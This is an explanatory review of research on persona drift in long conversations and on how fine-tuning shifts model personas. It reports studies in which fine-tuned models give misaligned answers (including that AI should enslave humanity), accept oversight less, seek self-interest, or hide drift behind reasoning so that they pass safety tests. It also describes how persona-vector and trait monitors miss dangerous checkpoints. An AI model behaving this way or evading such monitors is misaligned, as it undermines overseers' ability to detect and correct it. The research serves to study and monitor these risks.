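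## How personas drift during long conversations

The persona of the anxious, untidy 24-year-old nurse has drifted if she has become calm and orderly by the fiftieth message while it is still the same afternoon in her life. How much drift researchers find depends heavily on how they measure it and what they compare it with.

### Measuring drift

Researchers measure drift by taking the same measurement at several points in a conversation and comparing the results with a reference. The reference may be the persona's answers before the conversation began, the traits in its prompt, or a control conversation of the same length.

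One method is to repeat a question. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask a persona about its concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again at intervals. An embedding model, which is a separate network that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, then converts each answer into numbers. Drift at turn t is

drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, E is the embedding and cos is the cosine similarity. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and the nurse answered a question about how she feels.

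| The nurse's answer | Embedding | Cosine with first answer | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| After 10 turns | (3, 2) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| After 20 turns | (3, 1) | 0.89 | 0.11 |

For the last row, the cosine is (1 × 3 + 1 × 1) / (√2 × √10) = 4 / 4.47 = 0.89, so the drift is 0.11. An answer at (1, 3) would have the same drift. If the first number rose with worry and the second with cheerfulness, a nurse who had grown more anxious would get the same score as one who had grown more cheerful. Changing only the wording of an answer also moves its embedding, so a researcher needs to know how much answers vary when no conversation has taken place.

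A judge model's ratings can describe how a persona has changed, for example that it is "less inattentive than before", but they depend on which model does the judging. The judge also has to rate short passages separately to show when a change happened. In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) had five models infer each speaker's Big Five traits from a whole debate. Ratings like these can reveal an unconvincing persona, but they can't show when the model departed from it.

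Software can record the projection on an internal direction for every reply without a judge, but researchers still have to establish what a change in that projection means for behaviour.

Different ways of measuring drift can give different results for the same conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models kept describing their persona correctly when asked, but showed it less over time in what they said unprompted. Repeated questions alone would have missed that drift. A similar gap exists between models' self-reports and their behaviour in single tasks.

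### Two models in one conversation

Drift from an assigned persona can begin early in a conversation. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues let copies of LLaMA-2-70B talk to each other and found that the models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Many later studies also use conversations between two models, because they are cheap to produce and need no human participants.

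Some of the drift in such conversations comes from confusion about which speaker is which. A chat model reads a transcript whose labels distinguish its own earlier messages from the other party's. When two models share one transcript, a label that is right for one can be wrong for the other. To address this, Luo and Laban store who said each line, then relabel every line as "self" or "partner" for whichever model speaks next, without changing the words or their order.

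The test used 50 personas seeking advice or support, each in three conversations of up to 20 messages. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus each played both sides. Relabelling reduced drift for all nine combinations of model and question type. The largest reduction was 0.042, for GPT-4o-mini's answers about emotions (d = 0.75). The smallest was 0.006, for DeepSeek's answers about motivations, and could be due to chance.

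Relabelling had a much clearer effect on echoing, in which a persona takes over its partner's role, as when a client who came for advice starts giving it. With the ordinary transcript, human readers found echoing in 9 to 82 percent of conversations, depending on the pair of models. With relabelling, they found none in any of the nine pairs. A judge model still flagged 3 to 24 percent of the relabelled conversations, so a study that relied on the judge alone would have reported echoing that human readers did not find.

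The drift formula is weak in this setting because it counts a client's relief as drift. Many of the personas start out worried, and a worried client who receives good advice should feel better by the end. Lower drift on questions about emotion could therefore mean that a persona is steadier, or that it responds less to what it hears.

### Reminding a persona who it is

Leins and colleagues tested whether reminders keep a persona from drifting. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with high or moderate symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms in those messages alone, each from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54. The judges agreed closely, and their average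 had a reliability of .97.

The researchers compared a short reminder to stay in character, the full description of the persona, and an instruction about specific behaviours. Another model wrote the instruction after reading the latest ratings, using two to four sentences to address symptoms that the student was showing too much or too little. Some conversations received the reminder or description at fixed times, and others received it only when the score had moved by about four points.

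| What the persona received | Mean score at first rating | Mean score at last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Reminder at fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description at fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

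Without intervention, the persona lost almost three quarters of its symptoms in 28 messages. Waiting for drift before intervening worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. Drift-triggered reminders and descriptions were also used more often, typically four or five times compared with three on the fixed schedule.

The 87 percent figure covers only the decline from the second rating onwards, when an intervention could first take effect. In the conversations without help, the score fell by about 12 points over that period (2.4 per rating), so roughly 8 of the 20 points were lost earlier. Over the whole conversation, the specific instruction reduced the loss by about 60 percent. The model that wrote the instructions was also given the ratings on the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure success. A test of other behaviour, such as how the student handles a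 disagreement, would show whether the instructions preserved the persona as well as its score.

None of the interventions had a lasting effect. Each stayed in the persona's context for a single reply. Under the fixed schedule, the score held roughly steady across intervals with an intervention and fell by about five points across intervals without one, although the intervals without one include the steep early decline.

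It is also unclear how much of the decline is drift. A student who has just described a chaotic lesson may move on to weekend plans, and a judge who sees only those four messages will find fewer symptoms. Ratings of real students' conversations would show how much less visible symptoms normally become as the subject changes. One result does point to drift towards how the model normally talks, since personas further from that manner seem to lose more. Earlier work had found almost no drift in the default persona or in personas with mild symptoms, so Leins and colleagues left them out.

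### Distortion before any drift

A persona can be wrong from the start and never drift. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built a simulated society of about 1,200 people from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Each persona had a real respondent's background and a high, medium or low position on two scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression.

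The personas, paired across cultures, discussed subjects such as the retirement age or AI in recruitment. After each discussion, each persona stored a summary and any change of mind, which became part of its next prompt. A judge model rated the values each persona expressed. Under a strict criterion, a persona counts as faithful only if it clearly leans towards its assigned values.

| Model | Missed the assigned values in the first two conversations | Drifted over the full history |
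|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 67.9% | 6.4% |

More than half of the personas never held the values they were supposed to hold, and only a few drifted later. Atif and colleagues probably understate the drift, because they compare the first two conversations with a full history that includes them. A typical persona had about six conversations, so those two make up about a third of the full history. Even if the drift rate were several times higher, it would be far below the rate of initial failure.

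The models had the most trouble with moderate personas. Those in the middle of both scales made up 19.8 percent of the assigned profiles but only 6.6 to 13.0 percent of the profiles at the end. The most common shift was among traditional personas, who moved from a middle position towards survival values. Telling a persona to argue persuasively was the strongest predictor of failure, multiplying the odds by 3.3 to 5.0.

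Removing the demographic details raised strict faithfulness from 44 to 71 percent in GPT-4o and from 45 to 68 percent in Gemini. The details may have called up stereotypes that overrode the assigned values. But this test used only 82 personas, spread evenly over all combinations of values. Fewer of them were in the middle of both scales, so the improvement may partly reflect personas that were easier to play.

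A study of simulated ageing should check how the model plays the persona at the starting age. If the model never plays the nurse as untidy at 24, a tidy nurse at 54 isn't evidence that the persona changed.

### An axis for the Assistant persona

The Assistant persona has no written profile to compare its behavior with, so Lu and colleagues looked for a reference inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With another model's help, they listed 275 roles, ranging from consultants and teenagers to ghosts and hives. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts for each role, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge removed answers that didn't show the role. The researchers then averaged the activations for the remaining answers into one list of numbers per role, much as for a persona vector.

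They then searched for the direction along which the roles differ most. In all three models, it ran from characters such as the bard, the ghost and the trickster to the evaluator, the analyst and the consultant. The three models arranged the roles along it in nearly the same way, with correlations above .92. The default Assistant sat almost at the consultants' end, while on other major directions it was nearer the middle. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis by a subtraction:

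Assistant Axis = mean(default Assistant activations) − mean(activations for all fully played roles)

A high projection on this axis means the model is close to its default persona. Steering confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. Qwen normally answered as a language model even when its prompt called it an economist. When Lu and colleagues steered its activations away from the Assistant end, its answers included an invented childhood in São Paulo.

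Most of the axis seems to exist before post-training, as the persona selection model would predict. Steering models without post-training towards the Assistant end made them complete "My job is to" more often with descriptions of the work of therapists and consultants.

### Where the Assistant persona moves

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other models act as users with a backstory and a subject to discuss. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The tested models moved only slightly during coding and writing, staying in the Assistant's range, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This pattern held for all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

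Lu and colleagues then fitted a regression on embeddings of 15,000 messages to test how well the user's latest message predicts the model's position on the axis. The latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how much the position changed from the previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice drew it away.

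This evidence suggests that the Assistant persona shifts more in response to each message than through gradual drift over time. A conversation can still move steadily away from the Assistant if each message from the user is more intimate than the last.

The low figure for change is not very surprising, because change depends on the previous message as well as the latest one, and the regression included only the latest. Suppose the latest message alone determines the model's position, and positions on neighbouring turns correlate at .8 because people tend to stay on a subject. The latest message would then explain all of the variation in position but only (1 − .8) / 2, or 10 percent, of the variation in change. The two results are therefore compatible with earlier messages having no effect of their own, though they don't prove it.

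The further a model's first reply was from the Assistant along the axis, the more often the model answered a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of .39 to .52 in absolute value. But the angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, and only the demon made harmful answers much more likely. The axis measures how far a model has moved from the Assistant, so another measure is needed to identify the character that replaced it. When Lu and colleagues limited how far activations could move along the axis, Qwen and Llama gave nearly 60 percent fewer harmful answers to role-play prompts designed to elicit them, without losing ability on four standard tests.

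### Personal questions in the middle of coding

Testing whether history itself matters requires keeping the latest message fixed and varying what came before it. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CONTEXTECHO*, using 57 long sessions in which a model writes and tests software for a user. The sessions came from 29 people who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, two programs that let a model edit files and run commands, and some involved thousands of steps.

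Their software copies a session at a chosen point, adds an unrelated question to the copy, records the answer and discards the copy. The original session never contains the question, so one measurement can't affect the next. The five main questions were personal ones about coding, such as which programming language the model likes best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like an assistant). An answer that disclaimed any preferences scored high, while one that simply named Python as a favourite scored low.

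As a control, the same model answered the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length. The drift gap is the difference:

drift gap = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session

Ding and colleagues first applied this to 23 models at up to 12 points in a single session of 9,643 steps. Seventeen of the models had a gap of at least 0.30. The table shows a selection.

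| Model | After filler | After the real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | +0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Llama and Opus 4.1 both have gaps near zero, but for different reasons. Llama disclaimed preferences regardless of what came before. Opus 4.1 stated them freely even after filler, so its score could not fall much further. The scale compares every model with the same idea of an assistant, which may not be the character each developer intended.

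The size of the gap also depended largely on the kind of question. Across the six models for which Ding and colleagues give a breakdown, it averaged 0.61 for personal questions about coding and 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user, but only 0.09 for questions such as "What is your name?" and essentially zero for simple factual questions. After a long session, the models still identified themselves correctly but spoke more readily as someone with tastes and opinions.

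### Early onset and a disputed size

Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly, so drift did not build up over the hours. Compaction, which replaces older parts of a session with a summary, made no reliable difference. In a closer study of four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps but one of 0.68 after 25, and Opus 4.1 never developed one.

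The particular history also mattered little. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, produced about the same gap as the real history. Models seem to respond to the general style of coding sessions, in which an agent describes in the first person what it has tried and what it would do next. Most of the 23 models were also reading a transcript by Claude rather than one of their own, so they may have been adopting Claude's manner. How each model drifts in its own sessions remains untested.

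The average size of the effect is in doubt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the only judge, the gap was 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5, the main model in the 57-session study. When five models from different families judged the answers, their averages ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, so they disagreed on whether there was any drift. The judges agreed that Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single figure. In tests of newer models in September 2026, again with Sonnet 4.6 as the only judge, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

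A formatting task provides evidence that needs no judge. The researchers asked for a single command with no introduction. Across three sessions, the four Claude models followed this instruction 18 to 53 percentage points less often after a real session than after filler, and their replies were typically 1.5 to 10 times as long. The one model tested on strict formats, such as an exact piece of data, still followed them. The real session also helped models choose the right next action, mainly because it contained the information they needed for the task.

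A short reminder restored almost all models to near the top of the scale. The reminder told the model that it has no aesthetic preferences, which is nearly the answer the judge rewards, so the recovery is less impressive than it sounds. In a test on Claude Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 without a reminder, 2.91 with it, and 2.99 when the researchers simply stated the instruction twice. Unrelated exchanges of the same form, such as converting units, also raised the score to about 2.0, so interrupting the session apparently helps a little by itself.

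### Why coding looks stable in one study and unstable in another

Lu and colleagues found that the Assistant persona stayed stable in coding conversations, while Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions. The difference in length, 15 turns versus thousands of steps, may not explain these different findings, because in the models that drifted, the gap appeared within the first 25 steps, well within the range that Lu and colleagues covered.

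The two teams also tested mostly different models, which explains some of the conflict. Llama 3.3 70B was stable in coding in both studies. The results for Qwen 3 32B are harder to explain. It stayed in the Assistant's range when Lu and colleagues gave it coding problems, but it drifted in all 57 of the other team's coding sessions, with a gap of 0.47.

The two results most likely differ because the model was replying to different kinds of messages. Lu and colleagues measured it while it answered coding questions, which keep a model near the Assistant. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about its tastes. A model can remain a conventional assistant while it codes and still give an unusual answer to a personal question, because the session has changed how it speaks about itself. The regression suggests that the latest message largely determines the model's position. The coding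 sessions suggest that the earlier conversation also changes how the model responds to some messages but hardly affects its responses to others.

The measures differ too. When Ding and colleagues asked Qwen personal questions after a coding session, its projection on the Assistant Axis was lower than without the session. Steering the activations back towards the Assistant end restored the projection, but the judge's score fell slightly, by 0.24. They steered only one layer, at a few strengths, and did not check whether the text remained fluent, so this is weak evidence about causes. It does show that the projection can't replace a rating of the answers.

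Researchers could settle most of this by recording Qwen's projection throughout one of the 57 sessions, on both the ordinary coding replies and the personal questions. If the explanation here is right, the projection would stay in the Assistant's range on the coding replies and drop only at the personal questions.

### Where two models end up

In all these tests, a user or a script supplied at least some of the messages. When two models talk freely, each one's reply becomes the other's latest message, and small tendencies can grow with each exchange. Anthropic reported in 2025 that two copies of Claude Opus 4 usually moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other, and then to exchanging symbols with hardly any words.

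Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested whether other models also have a typical destination, which they call an attractor. Models from six developers debated 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, with either a copy of themselves or a different model. The researchers converted each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so the remaining differences reflected the model more than the topic.

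Conversations between copies of the same model started out similar across models, then diverged by model. Each model's final replies on different topics were more similar to one another than to the final replies of the closest other model. The same pattern appeared when the researchers didn't assign sides in the debate and when they repeated some of the conversations. Each model therefore drifts in a characteristic direction in such conversations.

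In mixed pairs, the two models ended 24 percent closer together on average than they did when each talked to its own copy, though they did not move equally. Ko and Geiping score a partner's influence as 0 if a model ends where it does with its own copy, and as 1 if it moves all the way to its partner's usual endpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, at 0.27 over five partners, and its partners took up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.67, but its only partner was GPT-4o mini, from the same developer. Mixed conversations did more than blend two styles, since models also moved a good deal in directions that neither endpoint explains.

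These measurements describe the text of the replies, not activations, and they come from debates between default personas with at most an assigned opinion. Still, they raise a problem for simulations in which one model plays many personas living side by side for years, since each persona spends its life talking to copies of the same model. A shy clerk and a brash salesman might both grow more reflective and agreeable over twenty simulated years because the model's conversations tend to end that way. Running the same lives on two models whose conversations tend to end differently would help detect this, since changes that depend on the model rather than the character are probably drift.

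## How further training changes a persona

A change in persona caused by further training lasts after a conversation ends, unlike drift within the conversation. Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little more on a smaller dataset, to improve it at a task such as answering medical questions. They may also change its character without intending to.

### How bad medical advice spreads

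Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case of further training changing a persona in 2025. They fine-tuned a model to write computer code with security flaws, and it then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that the same code had little effect when the training data presented it as educational. The flaws alone therefore don't explain the change, and what they implied about whoever wrote the code seems to have mattered too.

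Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such changes spread. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on medical questions with unsafe answers, using many different training settings. They then asked the models about other subjects, such as do-it-yourself repairs (DIY), and a judge model identified the unsafe answers. The rates for the two subjects were closely related:

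Φ⁻¹(unsafe rate on DIY) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(unsafe rate on medicine)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 16 percent becomes −1, 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. The slope β measures how strongly a change in one rate carries over to the other. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe DIY advice 31 percent of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84 percent, the DIY rate would rise to 54 percent.

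For each pair of subjects in the main comparison, one line fitted all five models well (R² of at least 0.9). The line was less accurate for models left out of the fit, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice. Most training settings only moved a model along the line, so they limited the spread to other subjects by weakening the medical behaviour the model learned. Changing only the last three layers gave a flatter line than changing only the first three (a slope of 0.37 instead of 0.63 for DIY), so a model could learn the medical behaviour with less effect on other subjects. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers changed.

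The training data also greatly affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on harmful medical, sports or financial advice gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 percent of prompts on other subjects. Kaplan cites a study in which training on insecure code led to misaligned answers at a rate of 0.68 percent across nine open models.

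### Why narrow training has broad effects

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the network can already play. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found persona vectors early in pretraining that still worked after post-training, so such characters exist before any harmful fine-tuning begins. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such characters in four open models by splitting the activations into many narrow features and comparing these before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm became stronger, and those linked to safety and the assistant's identity became weaker.

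Steering individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models and could also return misaligned models to nearly their original rates. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that a model may have learned the character from such stories, but only training a model without them would show whether they are necessary.

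The results fit the persona selection model. But the assistant's own features weakened too, so the results also fit a rival view, which Kaplan adopts, that fine-tuning mainly erodes earlier safety training. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites another account, in which a network learns to behave badly in general because that is easier to learn than behaving badly only about medicine. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the question open. It also cites evidence that the usual misalignment score depends heavily on the judge and doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

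### Persona vectors as monitors

Persona vectors can predict and control the shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes in summarizing the work of Runjin Chen and colleagues. The simplest monitor gives a model the same neutral questions before and after training and compares the projections:

shift = (h̄_after · v) / ‖v‖ − (h̄_before · v) / ‖v‖

Here h̄ is the average activation over all the questions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the vector for anxiety was v = (3, 4), with length 5. If training moves the average from (2, 2) to (4, 3), the projection rises from 2.8 to 4.8. That shift of 2.0 is two fifths of the way from calm to anxious.

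A vector can also screen data before any training takes place. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Chen and colleagues proposed projecting training data onto persona vectors to flag suspicious datasets. One way to score each example is by its projection difference, which compares the answer in the dataset with the answer the model would normally give:

projection difference = (h_dataset − h_usual) · v / ‖v‖

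Suppose a developer wants to check three examples for anxiety.

| Question | Dataset answer | Projection | Usual answer | Projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of an operation | (6, 5) | 7.6 | (5, 5) | 7.0 | +0.6 |
| How to boil an egg | (5, 3) | 5.4 | (2, 2) | 2.8 | +2.6 |
| Best route to work | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (2, 2) | 2.8 | −0.2 |

The answer about the operation has the highest projection, but almost any answer to that question would mention danger. The answer about the egg is worth checking because it is much more anxious than the model's own answer. The average difference is +1.0, so training on these examples would probably make the model more anxious.

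This kind of screening requires access to the activations and a newly generated answer for every question. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a method that needs neither. A judge model reads a dataset and predicts how training on it would change a model, including its persona, so the predictions depend on what the judge detects in the data.

### How well the monitors work

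In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their own monitor tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Using training runs on four datasets, they fitted a formula for each model that predicts its rate of misaligned answers from shifts in these traits. They then applied the formulas to 468 copies of the models, saved at intervals during training on three other datasets. A copy counted as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned.

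| What the monitor uses | Prediction method | Dangerous copies missed | Safe copies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Seven traits | Linear regression | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| One persona vector for evil | Linear regression | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The best version, a random forest that combines many decision trees, missed only 4 of 217 dangerous copies. The single vector for evil also missed few, but it wrongly flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The improvement came from using a method that could capture more complicated patterns across the seven traits, since linear regression on the same traits did no better overall than the single vector.

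The monitor rarely gave early warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm at the same copy as the behavioural test in 16, earlier in four and later in four. It is mainly useful because reading activations takes less compute than repeatedly generating and judging answers.

Nghiem and colleagues also tested whether harmless training would trigger the monitor. They fine-tuned each model on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or sensible answers. In Llama, the sensible answers shifted the seven traits 72 percent as much as the dangerous ones but caused almost no misalignment. The monitor still distinguished the two by the pattern of the shifts, wrongly flagging only 0.9 percent of safe copies.

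A monitor fitted on one model may not work on another. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the random forest to the larger Qwen 2.5 14B without adjustment, it missed every dangerous copy. Refitting it on that model's own data reduced the misses to 16.4 percent. A monitor fitted on an aligned model also failed on a model that was misaligned before the new training began, so a developer who fine-tunes someone else's model can't rely on it to detect existing misalignment.

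### Traits that resist steering

Researchers can monitor a trait this way only if they can build a vector for it. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, a judge scored 53 traits from 0 to 100 in two open models, with and without steering. The researchers call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains little from it, and steerable if it starts lower and gains at least 10 points. They call a trait intractable if it starts low and barely moves, or if the model won't produce the examples needed to build a vector.

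| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering had some of its largest effects on exaggeration, sycophancy and making things up. The intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b included evil, which it refused to act out. The researchers therefore built a vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous. Adding this vector to the original model raised its average score for evil to as much as 62.

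The standard method can therefore miss a harmful tendency in a model, which is a serious gap in a safety monitor. The labels are less certain because gpt-oss-20b rated its own answers. The researchers leave open whether the classification would still hold after fine-tuning.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, found similar limits with their Big Five vectors. Strong steering raised nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100, but self-interest only from 7.7 to 20.8. Dependability started at 93.5, so it had almost no room to rise, but steering the other way lowered it to 68.9. A monitor for dependability could therefore detect a decline more easily than an improvement.

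### Why a detector may fail as a control

A direction in a model's activations can track a trait without producing the behaviour associated with it, so changing activations along that direction may not change the behaviour.

*Persona Vectors in Games* compares the projection on a persona vector, a judge's rating of the trait and the model's choices in Qwen 2.5-7B. When prompts encouraged altruism, the projections and ratings rose and the model gave away more money. Given $100 to share, the model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered with the altruism vector. In a game about making amends for another player's loss, however, strong steering tripled the altruism rating but increased the amount offered by only 50%.

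Steering the model toward forgiveness raised the judge's ratings of what it wrote, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. After a betrayal in a game about trust, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and then cautiously sent about $30. The steering vector came from answers that a judge had rated as forgiving, so it may mainly capture forgiving language.

A vector may also work only on text like the examples it came from. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built 36 vectors for writing styles from answers to short general questions. When they used the vectors to steer summaries and emails, many styles became much weaker, though a few, such as writing like a tweet, became stronger. Different judges scored the two settings on different scales, which may explain part of the difference. The study tested writing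 styles rather than character traits, but a vector for a character trait could have the same weakness and miss a change that appears only in emails.

The layer where a steering vector works best may not be the one where training has the broadest effect. Mukherjee and colleagues found that steering Qwen2.5-14B towards unsafe advice worked best in the middle layers, whereas fine-tuning spread the behaviour most when it changed the earliest layers.

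### Testing for drift at known doses

Kaplan's instrument measures drift through a model's answers. Its main test has 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, that check whether a model declines power or resources its task doesn't require. Two further sets check whether the model accepts human oversight and whether it refuses harmful requests. A classifier model labels each answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

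Much of Kaplan's work went into finding out how large the measurement errors are:

- Each model answered every question twice, so any difference between the two sets was noise. On self-interest, the difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, which is what chance would produce.
- The classifier caused only 2 to 16 percent of the noise. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers, so adding questions helps more than finding a better judge.
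- The smallest drift the test would detect 80 percent of the time is 2.8 times the standard error. This was about 3 to 11 points for self-interest, depending on the model, and halving it would take four times as many questions.
- When the test found no drift, Kaplan calculated how large a change it could have missed.

Studies that compare very low rates of misalignment often lack the precision to tell them apart. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

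Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers to produce drift of known strength. Kaplan compared each model with a copy trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general. Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, so Kaplan tested it with reasoning on and off. The table also shows how far Qwen's internal projection for power-seeking had moved, as a percentage of its movement at the highest share of harmful answers.

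| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen's internal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90 percent of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, it drifted steadily as the share of harmful answers rose. The model could therefore pass a safety test with reasoning on, then behave differently once an operator turned reasoning off to save money. In a separate experiment where 75 percent of the training answers were harmful, about 256 tokens of reasoning hid roughly four fifths of the drift.

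The reasoning didn't appear to conceal bad intentions, since at that dose the classifier rated it aligned about as often as it did the answers. Kaplan suggests that the training may have mainly changed how Qwen answers without reasoning first, because the examples contained no reasoning. Training on examples that include reasoning would test this.

The internal projections matched the model's behaviour when it answered without reasoning, which is not very surprising because Kaplan measured them in that mode. Harmless training also shifted them strongly. Training on correct medical advice alone moved the power-seeking projection about twice as far as the additional shift from harmful content, yet the model's answers on self-interest did not get worse. A shift along a trait's direction therefore shows that the model has changed, but not that it has acquired more of the trait. To establish that,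 researchers need to compare the model with one trained the same way on harmless data.

Kaplan also put 100 harmful medical exchanges into Qwen's conversation instead of its training data. Qwen's self-interest score was then within one point of its score after 100 correct exchanges. This suggests that material that changes a persona in training may not change it in conversation, but Kaplan tested this only with reasoning on, which may have hidden an effect.

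### What one overall score would have missed

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader test of seven aspects of alignment. The Qwen model trained entirely on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall, but the interval ran from −8.2 to +2.4, so there may have been no overall change. However, its score for self-interest fell by about 18 points and its score for accepting oversight fell by about 16, though the evidence for the drop in accepting oversight was borderline.

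These two falls nearly disappear in an average. Even if the other five scores had not moved, an equally weighted average would have dropped by only about 5 points, roughly the margin of error in that run. Picking the two largest of seven changes also tends to exaggerate them, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiments. On those questions, self-interest worsened by 12 points instead of 18.

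### Training a model to predict itself

Asking a model whether training has changed it may be unreliable, because models seem to predict their own behaviour poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared twelve models' predictions of their own behaviour with the results of nine behavioural tests. When the models saw only a general description of the situation, their predictions hardly correlated with what they did (.04). The correlation rose to .24 when they saw the exact test questions, but they did just as well when asked about capable AI agents in general (.28).

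Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became much better at predicting the behaviour covered in training, but the training also changed that behaviour. For example, a model that agrees with 60 percent of statements might learn to report that figure, but if the training also raises its rate of agreement to 70 percent, the report will be out of date. A second round of training on the new figure could change the behaviour again.

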